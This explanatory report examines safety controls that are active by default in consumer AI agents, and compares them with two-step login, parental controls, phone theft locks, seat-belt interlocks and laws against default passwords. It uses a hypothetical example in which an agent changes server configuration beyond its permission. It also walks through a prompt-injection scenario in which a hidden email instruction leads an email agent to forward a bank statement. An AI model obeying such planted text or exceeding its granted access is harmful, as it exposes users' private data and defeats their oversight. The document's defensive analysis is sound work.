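# Shipping consumer AI agents with safety controls active before first use

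## What does it mean for an agent's safety controls to be active before first use?

A consumer AI agent is a product for the general public in which an AI model takes actions through connected accounts, a browser or a computer. An agent can find a receipt in the user's mail, fill in the retailer's refund form and send it, whereas a chatbot explains how to ask for the refund. Copilot Cowork, for example, can send email, manage a calendar, handle files in cloud storage and repeat tasks on a schedule, according to Microsoft's August 2026 help article *Get started with Cowork*. ChatGPT and Meta's Muse have their own permission settings.

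Agents usually come with some safety controls, such as limits on what they may do, prompts for the user to confirm an action before it happens, and a way to stop the agent. These controls can be active from the start or stay off until the user turns them on. A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing, and a person who hurries through setup may never change it.

### How an agent acts

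An agent's model only produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are small programs that search a mailbox, send a message or open a web page. The model returns the name of a tool and the details to fill in, such as a search for emails since March that contain "invoice". The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model, which names the next tool. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or something halts it.

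The model can only request an action, so the surrounding software can refuse it before anything happens. However, whatever a tool returns, including a stranger's email, becomes part of the text the model works from, and attackers can exploit this. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes the attack, usually called prompt injection, in which malicious content in a document or on a screen overrides the agent's instructions and leads it to leak data or install malware.

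An agent reaches a mailbox or calendar through a connected account. The user signs in once, and the provider typically issues a digital key that the agent's software stores and can reuse. Closing the app does not cancel the key. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork runs in the cloud, so its tasks continue when the user's device is off, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide*. Users can toggle a connection off, which pauses Cowork's use of the account but keeps the connection, or disconnect it, which removes Cowork's access.

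### The kinds of control

A permission limit is a rule, enforced by software, on what an agent may read, change, send, delete or spend. An instruction telling the model never to delete mail is not a permission limit, because it is only text that the model can misread and a hostile message can override. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Microsoft post from October 2026, says, "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Its example is a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may read and write the website's files and read the server's configuration, but it may not change that configuration. If the model tries to change it to finish faster, the software is meant to block the attempt.

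An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* explains that Cowork's prompt for an email shows the full message with Send and Cancel buttons, and that pressing Send approves only that message. The same dialog has also offered "Always allow", which is a standing permission that covers later actions without another prompt.

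The term "spending cap" can be confusing because it can mean a limit on the cost of running an agent or a limit on what the agent buys. The spending limits described in Thurrott's *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Goes Out of Preview* let an organisation control what it pays to run Cowork. They would not stop an agent from buying an expensive flight. Preventing that would require a cap on purchases or an approval prompt at the checkout.

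Isolation keeps the agent's work apart from the rest of the computer. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several levels of isolation. A process boundary restricts which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. A separate session gives the agent its own user account and keeps it away from the person's desktop and clipboard. A small virtual machine, which was still on Microsoft's roadmap in June 2026, adds a boundary that the hardware helps to enforce. These measures do little to protect connected accounts, because even a perfectly isolated agent with access to a mailbox can send embarrassing mail from it.

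Activity logs record what the agent did. For work accounts, Microsoft keeps an audit log of every browser task that Cowork starts, and administrators can check it. Without a log, a user may struggle to work out what to undo, though a log prevents nothing by itself.

The last control is the stop control, which halts an agent's running and scheduled work without relying on the model to act. Typing "stop" into the chat does not qualify if the model has to read the word and act on it. In Cowork, the user can pause or cancel the current task with buttons, and scheduled tasks from a separate list.

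### When first use begins

First use should mean the first time the agent reads from or changes a real account, file or device. Reading counts because a mailbox holds password resets and medical letters, and because hostile instructions reach the agent through what it reads. Opening the app is a poor marker because the agent may have no account to act on at that point, and little can go wrong.

An agent's first action can come well after setup or during it. Someone might install an agent on Monday, connect a mailbox on Thursday and ask for a briefing at nine every morning. The agent would then first act on Friday, possibly while the user is asleep. Another agent might start indexing the mailbox as soon as the account connects, with three setup screens left. A protection that appears on the last of those screens comes too late, even though the user has not yet "used" the product in the ordinary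 sense.

### Five arrangements

A company can deliver any of these controls in five ways.

- Off until found in settings. The control exists, but setup never mentions it.
- Offered in setup but skippable. A screen presents the control, and the user can continue without answering.
- Required choice. The product will not work until the user has answered.
- On unless switched off. The control is active from the start, and the user can turn it off.
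- Fixed on. The control is active and the user has no switch for it.

The first two are opt-in controls, which stay off until the user turns them on. One product can mix several arrangements. Cowork cannot delete files in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, even if the user wants it to. Microsoft lists this as a limitation, not a safety feature, but in practice it works as a fixed permission limit.

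### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and identify the conditions under which it allows access. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

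The argument for the principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission that people need, the agent refuses a request, they complain, and the designer fixes it. If the designer forgets to forbid something, everything seems to work, so the gap can go unnoticed. For example, an email agent without permission to delete will fail the first time its user asks it to clear the inbox, but an agent that has this permission and never needed it will seem fine until it deletes the wrong folder.

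The principle also applies to consumer agents, but it works best when whoever grants access knows what they are granting. In a consumer product, that person is often a user who skips through setup and may not know what access they have granted.

Security agencies have since asked manufacturers to take on more of the burden. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad published guidance on products that are "secure by default", meaning that they resist common attacks out of the box and at no extra charge. The agencies also suggested replacing "hardening guides", which customers use to add protection, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of removing it. For an agent, this would mean that users who want fewer limits have to make the effort to remove them.

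Companies use the phrase "secure by default" more loosely. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) uses it to describe policies for developers who build agents and the connectors that link agents to apps. Such policies may well help, but they do not determine what a particular agent may do with a particular mailbox at first use.

### An agent that is off, and an agent with its controls on

In October 2025 Microsoft announced an experimental Windows 11 version of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's own apps and files. Microsoft promised that it would be "disabled by default" and would run only after the user turned on a Windows setting named "Experimental agentic features". This promise concerns whether the agent is on, not whether its safety controls are. Turning an agent off by default has some benefit because it reaches fewer people, but those who turn it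 on get whatever protections the company has included.

Microsoft separately said that Copilot Actions would run under its own account, in a contained workspace with its own desktop and access to a limited set of the user's folders. It "may request" further approval for sensitive steps, which is a weaker commitment than "will". Turning on the setting creates the account and workspace, so users don't have to look for them. For this reason, Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) calls the setting "a security feature" with no AI capabilities of its own.

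Microsoft later changed one of the two defaults without changing the other. In the first preview, turning the setting on allowed agents to read and write in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, and users could limit that access only by turning the whole setting off. From preview build 26100.7344, which Microsoft added to its support page in December 2025, Windows by default asks for consent when an agent requests those folders, and the user can choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent. The agent feature itself stayed off by default, so the change gave more control to people who had turned it on.

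Only an administrator can turn the setting on, but doing so turns it on for every user of the device. On a shared computer, other members of the household then have an agent feature turned on without having chosen it.

Microsoft's support page still lists the setting as off by default, but the agent it was built for, Copilot Actions, has probably been discontinued. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced the agent's release in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows, through a programme called Copilot Labs. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, a gradual account update starting on August 18, 2026 removes Labs and its experiments. Microsoft did not name Copilot Actions there, so its removal is an inference.

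Cowork, which Microsoft now offers in preview to personal subscribers, lets users turn off approval prompts for routine browsing but not for riskier actions. It shows prompts by default before certain actions, according to *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, a tutorial that the Windows 11 Forum member Brink posted in October 2026. A setting named "Allow Cowork to take actions on your behalf" lets it open tabs, take screenshots and interact with web pages automatically. *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork in Microsoft Edge on Windows 11* shows that this setting is off by default in Microsoft's Edge browser. Whatever the setting, purchases, messages to other people and account changes need the user's approval or direct involvement. Recurring tasks are a partial exception, because Microsoft may collect the approvals during setup so that the task can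 run unattended. The user then approves the action before its first run, but later runs may take place months after that approval.

### Pressing Skip on every screen

Suppose a woman connects an email agent to a mailbox she has had for fifteen years and skips every setup step she can. The agent has tools to search, read, draft, send and delete email. Its maker has built three controls: an approval prompt before each message is sent, a permission limit that blocks permanent deletion, and a stop button that works from her phone. She asks the agent to clear out old newsletters and answer anything urgent. One message in the inbox contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address. Assume the worst case, in which the model follows that instruction.

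| Arrangement of the three controls | What the agent can do after every Skip | What happens to the bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Off until found in settings | Read, send and permanently delete, with no prompt and no working stop button | It goes out, and she sees nothing |
| Offered in setup but skippable | The same | The same |
| Required choice | Nothing, until she answers the one screen without a Skip button | It stays put for now; later, her answer decides |
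| On unless switched off | Read and draft; sending waits for her approval, and the software blocks permanent deletion | A prompt shows her the outside address, and she can refuse |
| Fixed on | The same, with no way to loosen it later | The same |

The five arrangements produce only three different results for her. A control on a skippable setup screen protects her no better than one buried in settings. The screen helps only users who complete it, so its value depends on the skip rate, the share of users shown a setup step who continue without completing it. The difference between "on unless switched off" and "fixed on" appears later, perhaps in the second week, when she is tired of approving replies to her sister and tries to turn the control off.

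Required choice is harder to judge. It improves on the opt-in arrangements because the agent does nothing until the user has answered, but it doesn't guarantee that she has considered her answer. Someone who has just pressed Skip five times may well press whichever button gets her to her mail. If that button reads "Allow everything", she ends up with the same settings as under the opt-in arrangements, except that the company can now point to her consent.

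Even with the controls on, she is not entirely safe. The agent has read the hostile message along with the rest of her mailbox, and the approval prompt protects her only if she checks the address, which she may not do after forty harmless prompts. The limit on permanent deletion doesn't depend on her attention, but it interferes with her request because the agent can only move the newsletters to the trash folder.

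The stop button is the safety control that most needs to work without setup. A user is likely to want it for the first time when she notices a strange message in her sent mail and the agent is still running, which is a bad time to learn that the button had to be set up first.

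## What happened when safety features moved from optional to on by default?

The woman who pressed Skip on every screen is invented, but companies and governments have often switched real protections from optional to on by default. Their results help show whether people keep these protections on and whether they then come to less harm. The evidence that people keep them on is much stronger than the evidence on harm.

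### Research on default effects

In the best-known study of defaults, from 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state, and whether they would be organ donors there. One group was told that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and another that residents were donors unless they declined. A third group had to choose, with no default. Changing the answer took one mouse click. Only 42% agreed to be donors under opt-in, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. It is encouraging that requiring a choice worked about as well as a favourable default, but the participants had come to answer questions, unlike someone trying to get past a setup screen.

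Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. On average, 98% of people in opt-out countries counted as consenting, compared with about 15% in opt-in countries, according to the summary in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). The 98% includes everyone who never objected, even those who had never thought about donation.

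Counting more people as consenting to organ donation has not reliably produced more donors. Dallacker and colleagues followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to opt-out, and found no rise in deceased donors after accounting for existing trends. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 7%, which could be chance, while living donors fell by 29%. Their surveys and experiments suggest that living donations fell partly because people under opt-out more often believed the supply of organs was already sufficient.

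A transplant also needs surgeons, a suitable organ and, in many countries, the family's agreement. A software default depends on fewer other steps. A block on permanent deletion, for example, works as soon as it is active. The fall in living donors may still have a parallel in software, since a user who believes an agent is safe might check its work less.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that each compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, and in studies of yes-or-no choices the opt-out version raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

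The results varied widely around that average. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation. A company that turns a control on by default therefore can't assume its own product will see a 27-point effect.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why defaults work:

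- Effort. Keeping the default is easier than changing it.
- Implied endorsement. People read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- Reference point. People treat the default as what they already have, and giving it up feels like a loss.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design implied a recommendation, made the default feel like the status quo, and made opting out take effort. Defaults had larger effects in studies that rated higher on either of the first two. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. In real products and policies, it can vary a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

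The endorsement result matters for agents because it also applies to unsafe defaults. If an agent ships with permission to send email without asking, some users will take that setting as the maker's recommendation.

White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found in four experiments that defaults influenced people more when they had to decide quickly, and had little or no influence when they had longer. People usually hurry through setup, so defaults probably have a relatively strong influence there.

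Critics have since questioned the wider research on "nudges", which are small changes to how a choice is presented. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias and got 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, they got 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and judged the evidence inconclusive. They gave no separate figure for defaults.

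Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes what the near-zero average means. The correction assumes that true effects are spread evenly around their average, so if most published effects are positive, it implies that many negative ones went unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. In either case some nudges work, and the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular one.

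Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the default studies and found no sign that missing studies had inflated the result, but warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary so much. Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues reran the organ-donation experiment from *Do Defaults Save Lives?* and an earlier one, from *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, about consent to receive health information. The replication database FORRT lists the first replication as a success and the second as a failure.

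### Two-step login

Two-step login, also called multifactor authentication, requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a tap on the user's phone. It stops most thieves who have only the password.

Few people turned on two-factor authentication when it was optional. In January 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, as CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication* reported. He said Google had not made it mandatory because it feared the inconvenience would drive people away (The Washington Times, 2018). Even after recovering a hijacked account, only 3.1% of users turned it on, according to research by Google and the University of California cited in Duo Security's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor*.

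In 2021 Google began automatically enrolling people in two-step verification, starting with accounts that had "the proper backup mechanisms in place", according to Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*. HKCERT's *Google to auto-enroll 150 million user accounts into 2FA* explained that an account needed either a backup mobile device or a Google app that could confirm a login. Kim (2022) announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and had seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users".

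News reports differed on what the 50% figure compares. 9to5Google described it as a comparison with people who were not enrolled. Guemmy Kim, Google's director of account security, told Dark Reading that it compared the same users before and after they adopted two-step login (*Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change*). Her explanation fits the wording of the announcement better.

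Comparing the same people before and after the change avoids comparing careful users with careless ones. But it can't separate the effect of the new login from anything else that changed in those months, such as a lull in attacks or another protection that Google added. Kim's announcement also left out how many accounts attackers had taken over, how long the two periods were and how many people switched the feature off again. A fall in account takeovers is easy to believe because the way two-step login blocks a stolen password is well understood, but the size of the fall is much less certain. Kim expected later groups to gain more, because the first users may already have been more careful than average.

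In October 2019 Microsoft introduced "security defaults", a package of settings that includes two-step login, for every new customer organisation. Microsoft reasoned that new customers want to set up email and file sharing as fast as they can and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". Administrators could still turn the package off.

By May 2022 more than 30 million organisations had the package, and they suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customer organisations overall, according to Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*. This figure is weaker evidence than Google's because it is partly a comparison between different kinds of customer. The overall group includes the protected organisations, along with older ones that may have outdated software or more data worth stealing.

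The retention figures are easier to interpret. According to Microsoft, 94% of the 20 million customers on free plans who received the package kept it. Some may not know they have it, but it still protects them.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates how well two-step login protects accounts. Specialists at Microsoft reviewed a sample of business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and the researchers scaled up the results to all business accounts. They estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without two-step login and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a rate about 99% lower.

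The gap between Google's 50% and this 99% may partly reflect differences in how the figures were produced. Meyer and colleagues compared two groups of accounts that had not been randomly assigned, and organisations that require two-step login probably take other precautions too. They also studied business accounts, whereas Google's figure covers mostly ordinary consumers. A consumer company that turns on a similar control should not promise a 99% reduction. It could measure the effect by turning the control on for randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing those who have it with those still waiting.

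Microsoft has since made its defaults stricter. When it extended the package to existing organisations in 2022, administrators could opt out or postpone it for up to 14 days, and their users then had another 14 days to register a second proof of identity. Microsoft removed the users' delay for new organisations in December 2024 and began removing it for existing ones in January 2025, because it said the delay left accounts exposed. Microsoft says that by November 2025 it required two-step login for all users of Azure, its cloud computing service. In 2026 it made passkeys, which replace the password with a key stored on the user's device, the default way to sign in to its identity service for organisations.

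### Parental controls

Opt-in parental controls take even more effort, because a parent has to learn that the control exists, link an account to the child's and choose the settings. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 200,000 parents used its supervision tool. That is about one parent for every hundred teenagers. The Washington Post reported in the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022.

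From late 2013, Britain's largest broadband providers required new customers to accept or refuse a filter that blocks adult content for the whole household. The regulator Ofcom reported in 2014 that 5% of new customers accepted at BT, 8% at Sky, 4% at Virgin Media and 36% at TalkTalk. Many of these households had no children, so refusing was often sensible. In 2015 Sky began turning the filter on for customers who had never answered. Ofcom reported at the end of that year that 30% to 40% of Sky's customers used the filter, compared with 6% of BT's. The companies' customers may have differed in other ways, but the gap is in the direction expected from research on defaults.

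In September 2024, Meta began placing teenage Instagram users in "Teen Accounts", which by default have private profiles and limits on who can message them. In April 2025, Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so this figure doesn't show how many wanted them. It also leaves out children who gave a false age.

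A high retention rate means little if the controls don't work. In September 2025, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups published tests of 47 safety tools on Instagram. They judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta rejected the findings as misleading. Retention figures can't settle the dispute because they don't show whether a control that appears as "on" blocks what it should.

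### Phone theft locks

A theft lock makes a stolen phone unusable without the owner's password, even after the thief erases it. Apple introduced one, Activation Lock, in September 2013. At first it worked only if the owner had turned on Find My iPhone, the service that locates a lost phone.

Police figures from the following months suggest that the lock deterred thieves. In June 2014 a group led by New York's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney compared the six months before and after the lock's release. Robberies of iPhones in San Francisco fell by 38%, while robberies of Samsung phones rose by 12%. In London, thefts of Apple devices fell by 24% and thefts of Samsung devices rose by 3%. A general drop in street crime should have affected both brands, so this is better evidence than a fall in Apple thefts alone. But the figures count police reports, not thefts per phone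 in use, and some thieves may have switched to Samsung phones.

California then passed a law requiring smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015 and sold in the state to include a theft lock and prompt the owner to enable it during setup. The owner may decline, so the law is a little weaker than the on-by-default requirement that news reports often described. Apple had already gone further in September 2014, when new iPhones began turning the lock on when the owner signed in to iCloud.

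The law can't explain the early fall in theft because it hadn't yet taken effect. Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that Americans had 3.1 million phones stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. Apple's lock is one possible cause, but mobile networks had also begun sharing lists of stolen phones and refusing to connect them. The figures therefore support the lock as a deterrent but provide little evidence about the extra effect of turning it on by default.

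Locks have not ended phone theft either. Londoners reported about 117,000 stolen phones in 2024, up from about 91,000 in 2019, although locks were standard by then. Thieves can sell locked phones for parts or snatch phones while their owners are using them unlocked. In October 2025, London's police said they had broken up a network suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China.

### The seat-belt interlock

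The clearest failure was the seat-belt interlock, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required in most new cars from August 1973, beginning with the 1974 models. The car would not start until the driver and any front passenger had fastened their belts. A sensor in the seat detected the passenger by weight, so a bag of groceries or a dog could also keep the car from starting.

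The interlock made more people wear belts. Leon Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in 1975 that 59% of drivers observed in cars with the interlock wore a belt, against 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a warning light. The other 41% had got around the interlock, some by disconnecting it and others by fastening the belt once and sitting on it.

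Owners complained to Congress, which in October 1974 barred regulators from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. Regulators therefore lost a milder tool along with the one that people hated, and Congress did not relax these limits until 2012. Seat belt use rose to about 91% by 2024, mostly after states made it compulsory and police enforced the laws.

### Why the interlock failed and the other controls lasted

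The interlock inconvenienced drivers on every trip, even a ten-metre one out of the garage. By contrast, Microsoft's security defaults require a second proof of identity from most users only when a login warrants it, such as one from an unfamiliar location or device, and a phone lock requires almost nothing of the owner until someone steals the phone.

The controls also differ in who can turn them off. The interlock had no off switch, so drivers who disliked it had to bypass it or ask Congress to remove it. Users could turn off Google's and Microsoft's early defaults, though few of Microsoft's free customers did. A phone's owner can turn off its lock with a password that a thief doesn't have. An agent's controls need the same restriction, so that the user can loosen a limit but the model can't.

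Whether people could see the benefit seems to explain less. Drivers rarely saw what the interlock did for them, which may have made the annoyance harder to accept. But users of two-step login seldom hear about the attacks it stops, and most of Microsoft's free customers kept it anyway. Even among people who had just lost a Google account to a hijacker, hardly any turned it on. People seem to tolerate a protection whose benefit they never see, as long as it rarely bothers them.

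These cases differ in too many ways to prove which factor matters most, and the interlock was also the only feature that a government imposed and users could not decline. They still suggest that users will accept some of an agent's controls more readily than others. A block on permanent deletion and a working stop button resemble the phone lock, because users hardly notice them on an ordinary day. An approval prompt before every message is closer to the interlock, and "Always allow" lets tired users bypass it.

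## Did laws against default passwords make connected devices safer?

Laws against default passwords require far less of the owner than the seat-belt interlock did. A default password is the one a device ships with, and for years many manufacturers used the same one for every camera or router of a given model. California, Britain, the European Union and Australia now restrict this practice. The laws have probably made logins on new devices safer, but no one seems to have measured whether attackers take over fewer devices as a result.

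### How Mirai took over devices

Mirai, a program that spread across the internet in 2016, made the danger of shared passwords widely known. It tried random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted telnet, an old method of remote login. When it found one, it tried usernames and passwords from a list of 64 well-known factory combinations. If one worked, Mirai reported the device to a central server so that the device could receive a copy of the program and start searching too. The first version broke into devices only this way, according to *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* by Bursztein, one of the researchers who studied it.

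The list could be short because each entry worked on many devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a set of slides by Antonakakis, April and Ma, matches 26 of the list's 46 passwords to cameras and video recorders, four to routers, two to printers and one to an internet phone. The other 13 were too generic to match to a type of device. The security company Flashpoint said that one login, the username "root" with the password "xc3511", had given access to most of the devices Mirai controlled, according to Security Affairs' *More than 500,000 IoT devices potentially recruitable in the Mirai Botnet*.

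Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, forming a botnet, a group of machines that an operator controls remotely. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, the botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

Mirai's operators used the devices to flood websites with more traffic than they could handle. In September 2016 they hit the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, by far the largest of 269 attacks on his site since 2012. The French hosting company OVH reported an attack of about a terabit per second from 145,000 devices. On October 21 an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Bursztein thinks the attackers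 were targeting gaming services and disrupted these sites unintentionally.

Bursztein attributes all 600,000 infections to the password list, which is probably too many. In late November one group added an exploit for a flaw in home routers to its version of Mirai, and knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to infect them. The botnet peaked at about the same time, so some of its growth may have come from that flaw. The earlier figure of 200,000 to 300,000 is a safer estimate of how many devices were infected through passwords alone.

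A unique password for each device would have stopped this method, in which attackers try the same few logins on large numbers of devices, hoping that some owners never changed the defaults (*Best Practices for IoT Security*, 2020). With unique passwords, an attacker who learned one camera's password could use it only on that camera.

### What the laws require

California passed the first of these laws, SB 327, in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. It requires manufacturers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features, and *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) describes it as one of the first US rules to require this of the makers of all such products. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, the manufacturer can comply by giving each device its own password or by making the owner create a new login before first use.

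Britain's rules are more detailed. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, usually shortened to PSTI, in 2022. The password rule is in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), which took effect on April 29, 2024. A password must be either unique to the individual product or chosen by the user. A unique password must not be:

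- part of a simple series, such as "password1" and "password2";
- based on publicly available information;
- based on a serial number or similar identifier, unless the manufacturer scrambles it with an accepted form of encryption or keyed hashing;
- otherwise easy to guess by the standards of a competent cryptographer.

The British rule does not apply while a product is in its "factory default state", meaning its state after manufacture or a factory reset. A camera may therefore leave the factory with the same password as every other camera if setup replaces it. Carla V puts the rule more simply in *Smart devices*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tells shoppers that manufacturers must not supply devices with default passwords that people can easily find online. The difference matters if a device can go online before setup is finished, because attackers could then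 reach it while the shared password still works.

The British regulations also require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. Computers and most tablets are exempt, as are medical devices, smart meters and car chargers. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the rules. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

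Britain took its password rule from ETSI EN 303 645, a voluntary standard that the European standards body ETSI published in June 2020. The standard grew out of a British code of practice and has 13 groups of requirements for consumer devices. Its first provision requires that once a device is out of its factory default state, every password must be unique to that device or set by the user. The British government at first made only three parts of the standard compulsory.

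The European Union used its existing law on radio equipment, which covers products with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Since August 1, 2025, internet-connected radio products have had to protect networks and, where relevant, personal data and payments. The law leaves the details to technical standards, mainly the three-part EN 18031. Under EN 18031, a factory password must be practically unique to the device, or the device must force the owner to change it before or at first use. Manufacturers that follow the standard can generally certify their own products.

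EN 18031 also contained clauses that would let a user decline to set a password. When the European Commission recognised the standard in January 2025, it refused to accept this option as proof of compliance, so a manufacturer whose product lets the user skip the password must have an independent body assess it. The later Cyber Resilience Act requires secure default settings more broadly, without a specific password rule.

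Australia's mandatory standards for smart devices took effect on March 4, 2026, according to MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*.

### Compliance before the British rules

The British government commissioned a survey of manufacturers just before its rules took effect. The interviews ran from January 10 to March 20, 2024, so the results are a baseline and can't show whether the law worked, even though the government published them in December 2024, eight months after the rules took effect.

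For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), researchers identified 394 manufacturers that sold connected products in Britain. They hoped for up to 150 interviews but got 33 responses. Seventeen of the 33 manufacturers (52%) said that all their products already met the password rule. Another 12% had introduced it for some products, and 18% said it was not relevant to them, perhaps because their devices had no passwords. None said they would ignore it altogether, and 76% thought they were very likely to comply by the deadline.

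These answers probably make the industry look better than it was. Some companies refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply, and nearly half of those that took part were headquartered in Britain. The researchers also searched the websites of 70 manufacturers for evidence of compliance, but did not try to log in to any devices. They judged 32 of the manufacturers, or 46%, at least "somewhat compliant" on passwords, which could mean meeting only one element of the rule.

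Even so, both figures suggest that many manufacturers had dropped shared passwords before the British law became enforceable. California's law, the ETSI standard, the bad publicity from Mirai and the announcement of the British law may all have encouraged this.

### Evidence since the rules took effect

The best test would be to buy a large sample of devices each year and check their passwords, but the published checks mostly measure other things. SafeShark, a company that sells compliance testing, looked at 124 products around the April 2024 deadline and said 92 of them (74%) broke the rules. Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices* gives figures for missing contact details and update periods, but none for passwords.

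The consumer group Which? checked listings for wireless cameras and smart doorbells on Amazon, eBay and Temu in the first two days of the law. It judged that 248 of the 282 listings (88%) broke the rule on update periods, including all 82 on Temu. Many of the products had no brand, and so no website for publishing an update policy. Which?'s *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* also points out that online marketplaces have little responsibility under the law, because the government declined to count them as distributors. Sellers that break the update rule may well break the password rule too, but Which? did not test this. Established brands did better in a separate Which? survey of more than 120, in which 23% had no published update policy, according to The Independent's *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*.

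Direct evidence on passwords is encouraging but limited. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for device owners, examined six consumer devices and found no shared default password on any of them. One was a TP-Link Tapo camera, the type of product that Mirai had exploited most. Its separate device login is off by default and has no password until the owner creates one. The study also cites earlier research on 270 consumer devices. Of the 170 whose manufacturer documentation researchers could obtain, only 4.7% had a documented default password, most often smart TVs. However, manufacturers might not document a bad password, and six devices are too few to represent the market.

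The longest series of measurements covers another duty in the British law, which requires manufacturers to tell people how to report security flaws. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) checked manufacturers' websites every year from 2018. The share with a reporting policy rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 24% in 2023, then to 35.6% in 2024, when the rules took effect, and 40.5% in 2025. Some of the new policies name the British law, which is good evidence that the law changed what those companies did.

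Panesar and colleagues also sampled popular brands stocked by large shops. In 2025, 86% of the sampled brands at British shops had a policy, compared with 78% at shops elsewhere in Europe and 77% at American ones. But the American figure had risen from 45% in a single year, faster than Britain's, even though the United States has no equivalent national law. Manufacturers may have adopted one policy for every country in response to British and European rules. The researchers also changed how many brands they sampled at each shop, which could explain part of the rise. A company can publish a web page without changing its products, so this duty may be easier to meet than the password rule.

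OPSS has published little about what it finds. In the year to March 2026, it completed more than 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 flaw-reporting policies, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. OPSS says this work gave it "a clearer baseline of compliance", but it did not publish the share of products that passed. Its list of formal enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 includes none under the product security law, although OPSS did issue notices about a network cable, external doors, toys and foaming soap. OPSS prefers to help companies correct mistakes first, so the lack of such actions could mean that most companies comply or that the regulator has been lenient.

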